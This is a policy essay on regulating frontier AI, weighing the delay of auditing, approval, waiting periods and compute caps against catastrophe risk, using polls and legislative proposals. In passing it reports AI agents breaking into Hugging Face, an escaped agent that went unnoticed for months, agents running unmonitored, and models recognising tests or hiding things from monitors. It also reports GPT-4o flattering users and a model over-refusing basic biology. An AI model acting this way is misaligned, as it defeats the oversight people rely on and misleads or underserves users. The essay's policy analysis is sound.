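An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how to avoid this. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as just inside the limit. For about half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois's new law leaves AI developers to hire their own auditors, which is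 closer to the system that failed in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on developers would cost little more, and would also address Karpf's question about salaries.

A right of appeal protects a company from an arbitrary refusal only if the appeal is decided quickly. The European Commission fined Google over its shopping service in 2017, and the courts gave their final ruling in 2024. If an AI company had to wait seven years to win its case, its model would be obsolete by the time it could be released. Britain handles merger appeals faster. When its competition authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision in April 2023, the appeal tribunal set a hearing for July. Speed matters even more for AI appeals because the block should stay in force until the ruling, since a release might be impossible to undo. Competitors and the public might also have a right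 to appeal approvals, which would give some protection against a regulator that was too friendly to AI companies.

Public reporting is the least burdensome remedy. If a regulator had to publish its reasons and the time it took over each application, there would at least be some evidence of any favouritism. Companies could report what their most capable internal model can do, how long they have been using it and who has access. That would reveal the internal-use gap without forcing them to release anything. Companies will want to keep some of this secret, which is justified where disclosure would help an attacker, but officials or auditors could see the full version. However, reporting doesn't take power away from anyone, and a company can carry on as before even if its reports alarm readers.

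Open-weight models take some power away from developers and governments. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and neither the developer nor a government can switch off every copy. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission, and start-ups can build on it without depending on a competitor. But whoever pays for training can stop publishing weights at any time. An open model also gives little protection against a company that has a much better private model, or that has the same model and a hundred times as many chips to run it on.

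Users can remove an open model's safeguards with a modest amount of further training, and nobody can recall the model if it turns out to help people design weapons or break into hospital computer systems. A thorough check before publication is therefore more valuable for an open model than for one that a company can withdraw. Developers could wait some months after a model's first release to publish its weights, which would give defenders time to repair the flaws it can exploit, but a longer wait would leave everyone else further behind the leading companies.

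## What the public, patients and experts say they want

In polls, large majorities in several countries put safety ahead of speed. But pollsters rarely tell respondents how long the wait would be or what they would lose by it, so the answers are weak evidence of how much delay people would accept.

### Safety before speed in health care

The Health Foundation, a charity, was the research partner for Britain's national commission on medical AI. *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combined the foundation's annual polling with public workshops. It found that the public largely supports medical AI, provided it is accurate and humans oversee it.

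The figures from the 2025 poll are in the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). Between 30 July and 1 October 2025, the foundation surveyed 8,000 people in the UK aged 16 or over. It showed them pairs of statements and asked which was more important when using AI in health care:

| First statement | Chose it | Second statement | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
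| Strict rules are in place | 71% | Companies are encouraged to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the AI's outputs | 70% | People get test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | We can explain their results | 50% |
| People always get health advice from a person | 55% | People get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% |

The third pair comes closest to testing whether people want a human in the loop, but it doesn't specify whether the check takes an hour or a month, or how many errors it would catch. The last pair also offers a choice between a human and speed, but a much smaller majority chose the human. A policymaker who quoted only one of these results could make the public look either determined to have human involvement or almost evenly split.

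The foundation also told half its respondents that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half that nobody was meant to check them. Support was markedly lower without the check, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Even with the check, only 50% were happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment, while 35% were not. This is better evidence than the paired statements because each person saw only one version, with no cue that the question was about checking.

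Health staff, who would have to check AI's work, trust it more than the public does. Among 2,027 National Health Service (NHS) staff, 50% agreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. Staff may know more about the tools, but such confidence also makes automation bias more likely.

In the workshops, 78 people discussed the subject at greater length in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff during March and April 2026. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, they generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. That standard is demanding, because patients on a waiting list don't have a clinician with enough time. Participants valued speed as a way to reduce waiting lists, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They accepted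 lighter rules for administrative tasks.

Americans also want a person to make the final decision. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. Even for translation, where 78% were open to AI, twice as many wanted a human to review the result as were content without a review. When asked about patients' health, 37% expected AI to lead to better outcomes and 36% expected worse.

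Older people, who have the most to gain from new treatments, are more hopeful. Among people aged 65 and over, 42% expected better outcomes and 26% expected worse. Among those under 30, who lose least by waiting, 31% expected better outcomes and 45% expected worse. Yam and colleagues found that poorer Americans were more doubtful about using AI for prescription refills, the task Utah has been testing. Among lower-income adults, 59% were open to it, compared with 86% of upper-income adults, although people who struggle to see a doctor might benefit most from automatic refills.

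What people do can differ from what they tell pollsters. King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% of the British public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. A person can want human checks in general and still use a chatbot when the alternative is a week's wait.

### Slower, but not stopped

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents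 could give both goals the top rating, so they did not have to choose between them.

Two other polls that month had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about scientific advances. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which isn't the same as supporting pre-deployment approval.

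In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, came closer to asking about approval. Of the 2,000 American adults it surveyed, 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. The 64% includes people who want a ban as well as people who want proof first, and no existing approval rule requires proof of safety.

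In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup did not specify how much slower development would be. A delay of a few weeks is easy to accept, but most people would find slower development harder to accept if the question mentioned a cancer drug arriving two years late.

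In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries saw pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and had to choose one from each pair. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features separately to estimate the effect of each. People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it promoted safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features.

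If the features varied independently, the two proposals had the same goal in half the pairs, so the safety proposal would have won about 62% of the time when the goals differed. This preference is clear but weaker than most of the headline polls suggest. It was weakest in India and in China, where it wasn't statistically significant. The proposals concerned workplaces, policing and warfare, so the result may not carry over to medicine, where the benefits of speed are more obvious.

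### How expectations set the price of delay

People who expect little from AI don't think they lose much when a rule delays it. In August 2026 Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

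A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Anthropic entered each person's answers into an economic model, which gave median growth in American output in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

The same delay would cost very different amounts at those two growth rates. Suppose a rule held growth in 2030 to 2% and the economy caught up a year later. With output of about $90,000 per person, the loss would be roughly $3,100 per person on the public's figures and $13,600 on the staff's. If people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, as American agencies assume, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts everyone's risk of death by at least 0.03 percentage points on the public's figures, or 0.14 points on the staff's.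 The respondents didn't forecast growth themselves, so these costs also depend on Anthropic's model.

Hopes for medical progress could greatly increase the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic found that 48% put curing disease among their top three hopes for AI. In the earlier calculation for people alive today, with an 80% chance of success, a year's delay had to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. That assumed earlier AI would prevent every death in that year. For someone who thinks it would prevent a tenth of them, the delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.06 points.

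Who gets the benefits matters as well. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the more than 7,300 adults surveyed in October expected AI to bring growth but not jobs. In both of Anthropic's groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Workers who expect to lose their jobs while the economy grows have little reason to make sacrifices for that growth to come sooner.

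Anthropic's staff are not neutral, because they benefit if the company succeeds and people who expect little from AI rarely take jobs there. They also see models before the public does, so their optimism may partly reflect better information. But people who expect great benefits from AI don't always oppose delay, because a system capable of Nobel-level discoveries could also be more dangerous. Amodei, for example, expects enormous benefits and still called for a slower pace in September.

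### Experts disagree about pace and danger

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, a gap that Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed in a 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the two groups had similar concerns about regulation, with 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worrying more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

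AI researchers were divided on the best pace of progress. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Models have improved so much since then that the answers are now mainly of historical interest. Scientists who use AI also have a stake in the pace of progress, since those in Codreanu and colleagues' survey already save nearly seven hours a week with it.

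Grace's survey also shows that expert estimates of catastrophe depend on wording. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, but chance probably doesn't explain a doubling in such a large sample. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

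A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced a wider gap. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts debate their estimates with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. After months of debate, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay would have to cut a 3% risk by about 0.74 percentage points, or a quarter, to be justified for people alive today. That is slightly more than the 0.6 points needed at an 80% chance of success, because waiting loses more lives when an early launch is more likely to go well. On the same assumptions, a year's delay would not be justified for people alive today if the risk were 0.38%, even if waiting removed it entirely.

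The superforecasters have since lost some credibility on AI. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. The AI experts' estimate of 8.6% was also too low. These errors are a reason to distrust a low estimate of AI's danger that assumes slow progress, although underestimating what AI can do isn't the same as underestimating its danger.

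### A patient who wants AI to slow down

In June 2026, The Atlantic published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an essay by Emma Pierson, an AI professor who carries a mutation that greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by age 40. Amodei, once her mentor, has predicted that powerful AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%, but Pierson still hopes for delays.

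One of Pierson's reasons is that she doesn't expect a cure soon. AI improves fastest where it can generate its own data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Cancer data come from laboratory work and clinical trials, which can't run at a computer's speed, and nobody may experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers haven't yet made full use of existing systems. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't contradict this argument, because she had already named mathematics as a field where AI does well.

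Because of this doubt, Pierson gives up less than the title of her essay suggests. Suppose a woman like her has a 2.5% chance of developing breast cancer in a given year and a one-in-six chance of dying of it if she does. If delaying AI by a year were certain to delay the cure Amodei predicts by a year, it would raise her risk of death by about 0.4 percentage points. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance of that, the expected increase is about 0.02 points. Another woman with the same mutation who trusts Amodei's prediction could reasonably want the opposite policy.

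Her other reason is that powerful AI would affect much more than cancer, and institutions aren't ready for it. She points to Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The company feared that someone might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology. This made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A slower release with more precise safeguards might have served cancer researchers better, so a faster release doesn't always bring more medical benefit.

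Dying patients have often wanted the reverse. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later gave some patients access before trials had finished. But the people who took those drugs bore most of the risk themselves, while a patient who wants a frontier model released early is also accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else, including Pierson. Patients have a strong claim to be heard about the harm of waiting, but being ill doesn't give them special knowledge of how dangerous the model is.

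### Asking with a price attached

Medical regulators can already use surveys to measure how much extra risk patients would accept for a given benefit. In a survey sponsored by the FDA, Martin Ho and colleagues asked people with obesity to choose between imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in the amount of weight lost, side effects and risk of death. In 2015 the FDA cited this survey when it approved an implanted device that had missed its main targets in a trial.

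The Health Foundation could add specific delays and error rates to its question about test results in the same way. It might ask people to choose between an AI's result today and a checked result in three days, where the check would catch an error in one case out of 500. Other respondents would see a wait of three weeks, or an error in one case out of 20. The wait at which half of them chose the AI's result would show how much they valued the check. Comparing patients waiting for a diagnosis with healthy people would show whether those who face the delay weigh it differently.

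For frontier models, pollsters would have to tell respondents how much an approval rule lowers the chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by more than a factor of seven. Pollsters could still give each group of respondents a different figure and ask how many months of delay they would accept. Researchers could learn from the answers what people value, but they would still have to estimate the risk itself.

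## Proposed rules for frontier AI, compared by delay and safety gained

Recent proposals for frontier AI range from a two-week wait to a ban with no end date. Most respond to the worry that AI systems will build their successors faster than people can check them. They differ on what should trigger a review, and on whether officials should judge a model's safety or simply limit the pace of research.

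### A red line and four safeguards

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other systems unless people explicitly approve the work and take part in it.

The delay caused by requiring human approval depends on what each approval covers. In August 2026, Anthropic's automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions. If people had spent one minute on each, the company would have needed about 100,000 full-time reviewers. If people approve only finished models, a meeting every couple of months is enough, but they are approving work that hardly anyone has seen.

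Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, concede that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and they work at Chinese as well as Western institutions. Instead of an approval procedure, they recommend four safeguards. Developers should have the first two in place before AI agents automate most of their research and engineering, and the other two before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities:

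- understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems;
- detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs;
- quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only inside the company;
- prevent people and AI systems from stealing the software.

A company crosses the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have crossed it. In March its research staff estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without, so giving it up would cut their output by three quarters. METR's more cautious figures for the overall pace of progress imply that it would slow by about 40%, which may be close to the effect of halving the staff.

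Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds communication tools, "not triggers for action", so nothing happens automatically when a company crosses one. They estimated that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began in 2025 would still be preparing them.

The first safeguard could slow research considerably. Clymer and colleagues don't want developers to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. Anthropic, which lets software choose the few flagged transcripts that people read, would have to show that this selection is trustworthy or hire many more readers.

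### From release tests to speed limits

In three texts published in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments step in at successively earlier stages. In June he proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that this went further than President Trump's executive order on AI because the tests would be mandatory.

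By September, Amodei thought testing finished models wasn't enough. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. As the next steps after embedded evaluators, he proposed that frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

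Amodei believes that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but he gives no figure. By the earlier calculation for people alive today, two years of delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

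*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turns these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could also block training and internal use, which would close the largest gap in the June plan.

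The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model could help improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

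Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. Two of Lifland's colleagues propose a different measure, a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable (Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). The last column below applies the earlier calculation for people alive today, with an 80% chance of success:

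| Measure | Estimated delay | Cut in catastrophe risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | less than 0.01 points |
| 14-day wait before AI research use | about 4 weeks | 0.05 points |
| 60-to-90-day wait before AI research use | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.18 to 0.25 points |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | about a year | 0.6 points |

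The estimates for the two waiting periods concern AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The other estimates concern the arrival of dangerous capabilities and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. All are very uncertain.

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because each generation of models starts late on improving the next. The pretraining delay has little effect because research continues in the meantime. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would hardly slow the industry as a whole, though it may well be substantial for Anthropic's market position.

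Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by upgrading in small steps. A wait also improves safety only if someone finds problems during it. One of Anthropic's escaped agents went unnoticed for about seven months, so a two-week wait would not have caught it unless someone had searched the records properly.

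The compute cap would benefit current users but make future users wait. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, the customers' share rises to about half. A hospital could then get more of today's AI sooner, which delaying releases would not make possible.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models shifting computing power from customers to safety research. In the model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the probability assumed at full speed. The shift delays no new capabilities, and also cutting capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. These are large gains for a loss of service, but they depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which Gan has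 to assume.

### Bills in Congress and a British compact

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

The most restrictive bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

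Such a pause could last years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. A pause of two and a half years would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive people. That ban would probably have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, and a strict reading could cover models already in use.

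Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the bill in which that agency would license both training and deployment. Auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges, and companies would need extensive liability insurance. Insurers might therefore become a second gatekeeper, though they would have no record of past catastrophes to help them price the risk.

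Britain's proposed Manchester Compact relies on agreement between governments. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong;
- governments and the public learn about risks and incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

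The compact so far has no approval power or waiting period. The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so a general text is easier to agree on than a binding one.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who decides | How long work could wait | What it touches | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line (2024) | AI improving AI | Unspecified people | Depends on what each approval covers | AI research | Loss of control |
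| Four safeguards (2025) | Level of research automation | Developers | No set wait | Work inside companies | Sabotage, theft, unprepared governments |
| Amodei's June plan | Compute threshold | Government, using outside tests | As long as the tests, or until the model is safe enough | Releases | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control |
| Amodei's September plan | Pace of progress | Companies and governments together | Perhaps a year or two | Frontier development | Loss of control, cyberattacks |
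| Amodei's November plan | Training, internal use or release | Government, using outside tests | 60 to 90 days for AI research, longer if blocked | Frontier development and releases | As in June, plus recursive self-improvement |
| Compute cap | Share of computing used | Auditors applying a fixed limit | About a year in total | Capability research | Intelligence explosion |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced development or deployment | New department | Until it writes rules, then case by case | Advanced AI, but not all AI | Superintelligence |
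| Khanna's bill | Training, deployment or self-improvement | New agency | Until safeguards exist and it approves | Frontier laboratories | Loss of control |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet specified | Governments and independent experts | None stated | AI in general | Loss of control, misuse |

### Strict review for models, faster review for medicines

Amodei wants stricter review of frontier models but faster review of the medicines and materials they help to produce. These aims are compatible up to a point, because the reviews cover different risks. A clinical trial can show that a drug is harmful whether a chemist or an AI designed it, but it can't show whether the AI would also help someone build a weapon.

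For drugs, reviewing the AI model causes far less delay than testing and approving the drug. If a model waits three months for review, and a drug it then helps design needs seven and a half years of testing and approval, the review adds about 3% to the wait. Reform that cut the drug's testing and approval time by a tenth would save nine months, so even with the model's review, patients would get the drug six months sooner than under today's drug rules with no model review. A new battery material might reach customers within a year, so a three-month delay would matter much more.

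Separating harmful uses from beneficial ones is harder when both rely on the same ability. A model that can design a vaccine has a lot of information about viruses, and blocking dangerous questions can also hold back medical research, as it did with Fable 5. Developers could give vetted laboratories access first, with records of what they do, as Anthropic did for security work with Mythos Preview. Researchers at well-known institutions would then get the model before equally good researchers elsewhere.

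A waiting period for AI research alone would better distinguish between uses of a new model. A drug company could use the model on its first day, but the developer would have to wait before using it to build the next one. However, the code that trains a protein model looks much like the code that trains a chatbot, so someone would have to decide which code counts as AI research. A rival laboratory could buy access and use the model for its own AI research unless the rule covered customers too.

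Speeding up drug review by replacing animal tests with an AI's predictions of toxicity can also make patients depend on that AI being right. A flawed model might design a toxic drug and then predict that it's safe. Regulators could reduce this danger by using separately built models and checking their predictions against trial results, but they would still need good evidence about those models. Dropping animal tests would therefore strengthen the case for reviewing the models.

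### The case against slowing down

Trump objects that the United States would lose a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call. That same week he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Days later, Kumar (2026) opposed a slowdown in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published in TIME.

If Trump is right, the main danger of delay is that a rival will win the race, and lost months of benefits matter little. Suppose a rival's victory would be a tenth as bad as a global catastrophe. A rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worthwhile unless it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than ten points. If the rival's victory would be just as bad as a catastrophe, the limit is one point. Trump's argument also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built, since finishing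 first would otherwise be no advantage.

China rejects the proposals for the opposite reason. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing described American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion is understandable. According to Stanton, Amodei would combine domestic rules with strong controls on chip exports, block Chinese access to foreign data centres and act against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). A government has little reason to agree to slow down while its rival tries to preserve a lead.

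In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written early in 2026, Dean Ball opposed safety and security standards for frontier models because, in his view, policymakers probably couldn't design good ones. He thought an attempt was more likely to make practices worse, and that advanced AI would soon change both what standards could achieve and what they should require. He later signed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the government to support tools for pacing AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball explains that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

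Some people who want a much slower pace share Ball's doubt about standards. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so decisions would rest on contested judgements and commercial pressure would favour approval. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model before intervening to braking only at the edge of a cliff. Ball concludes that governments should hold back for now, while Westover prefers a limit that starts before models become dangerous and doesn't require anyone to prove safety.

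Ball's objection is much weaker against a waiting period or a compute cap, since an official can apply these by checking a date or an audited account of compute. But such limits delay safe models as long as dangerous ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version of them if nobody works out the details beforehand.

### If only one country slows down

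A strict rule can move dangerous work abroad instead of preventing it. Suppose careful developers create a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a rule cuts this to 3% but drives some of their work to a country where the risk is 10%. If a tenth of the work moves, the overall risk falls to 3.7%. If more than about two sevenths moves, the rule makes the world less safe. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a modest rule that most developers follow can be better than a severe one that they can avoid by moving their work.

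Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If capability research were capped at 15% of American computing power, it would use 1.35 times China's total. If China spent 64% of its own computing power on such research, the share in Larsen and Dean's illustration, the United States would still use about twice as much.

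Parrack considers the objection that this advantage could disappear if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't. If the American total were split equally among four companies, each would have about half as much as the Chinese project. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed. A computing lead is therefore good evidence that the US could slow down briefly without falling behind, but it doesn't make a long slowdown safe.

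Slowing American companies could also slow Chinese ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This would slow them only to the extent that they depend on American work, and the effect would shrink as they approached the frontier.

The amount of international agreement needed depends largely on how long safety research takes. Amodei thinks researchers could achieve a lot in one or two years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

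Verification would let each side slow down without relying on the other's word. Satellites can help locate large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Finding that out requires inspectors or trustworthy records. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. An auditor can count chips and hours more easily than judge whether a model is safe. But a developer could do more with the same percentage of its computing power as it acquired more chips and its algorithms improved.

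Arms control offers a precedent for resident inspectors. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But a missile is much easier to recognise than an AI training run. Neither side had to show the other its missile designs, whereas inspectors of AI laboratories might need to see software that either government would like to steal.

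Countries can begin cooperating without inspections. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't delay research, and each side could learn about an escaped system early enough to help contain it. But it wouldn't give either side a reason to slow down, because neither could use it to check the other's laboratories.

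### Cheaper forms of oversight

Sampling is the least disruptive option, since people can read records while work continues. Anthropic's staff concentrate on the transcripts that software ranks highest, so they also need to read a random sample of the rest to find out what the software misses. If they read 300 of these a week and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest contained a serious problem. At half an hour each, that would take about four people. Reaching the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 did would take about 375 people, so sampling is poor protection against a single act of sabotage.

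Staged autonomy would let a new model first suggest experiments, then write code that people review, and only later run experiments by itself. Utah's pilots advance to the next stage after a set number of patients. A set number of cases would mean little at a company whose agents make about 370 decisions a second, so each stage should end with difficult tests, including attempts to catch the model hiding something. Even good results would be weak evidence if the model could recognise the tests.

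Narrow triggers reduce delay by exempting most AI. Under Amodei's June proposal, a company that builds a booking assistant on an approved model would need no further tests unless it trained its own model above the compute threshold. A model that flatters users, as GPT-4o did in 2025, could also pass, because that harm isn't one of the four listed risks. This is acceptable for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes, as long as other laws cover ordinary harms.

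Embedded evaluators can notice problems while a model is still in training, without causing delay. Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators might have noticed sooner that some of the company's agents were running unmonitored. But Amodei's proposal gives evaluators access but no power to stop work, so someone else has to act on what they find. Khanna's auditors would report to an agency that could withhold a licence, which would give their warnings more force but also give companies more reason to hide things from them.

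AI can also do some compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI systems will run safety tests, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and answer regulators' questions. This would help small companies most, but it wouldn't shorten a fixed waiting period, such as six months before a developer may distribute a model's weights.

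The paper proposes that a law should take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In its example, a developer would need permission to export a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect once an official determined that a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, wrongly clearing at most 1% of dangerous models and wrongly flagging at most 1% of safe ones. Waiting would spare companies the expense of complying before such a tool exists, but dangerous models could appear in the meantime.

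If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, even a tool that met this standard would flag about ten safe models for each dangerous one, and experts would have to review them all. Proving that the tool met the standard would be even harder. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to see it identify about 300 of them without missing any. Nobody has 300 models known to be that dangerous, so the official would have to rely on artificial examples or let the law take effect on weaker evidence.
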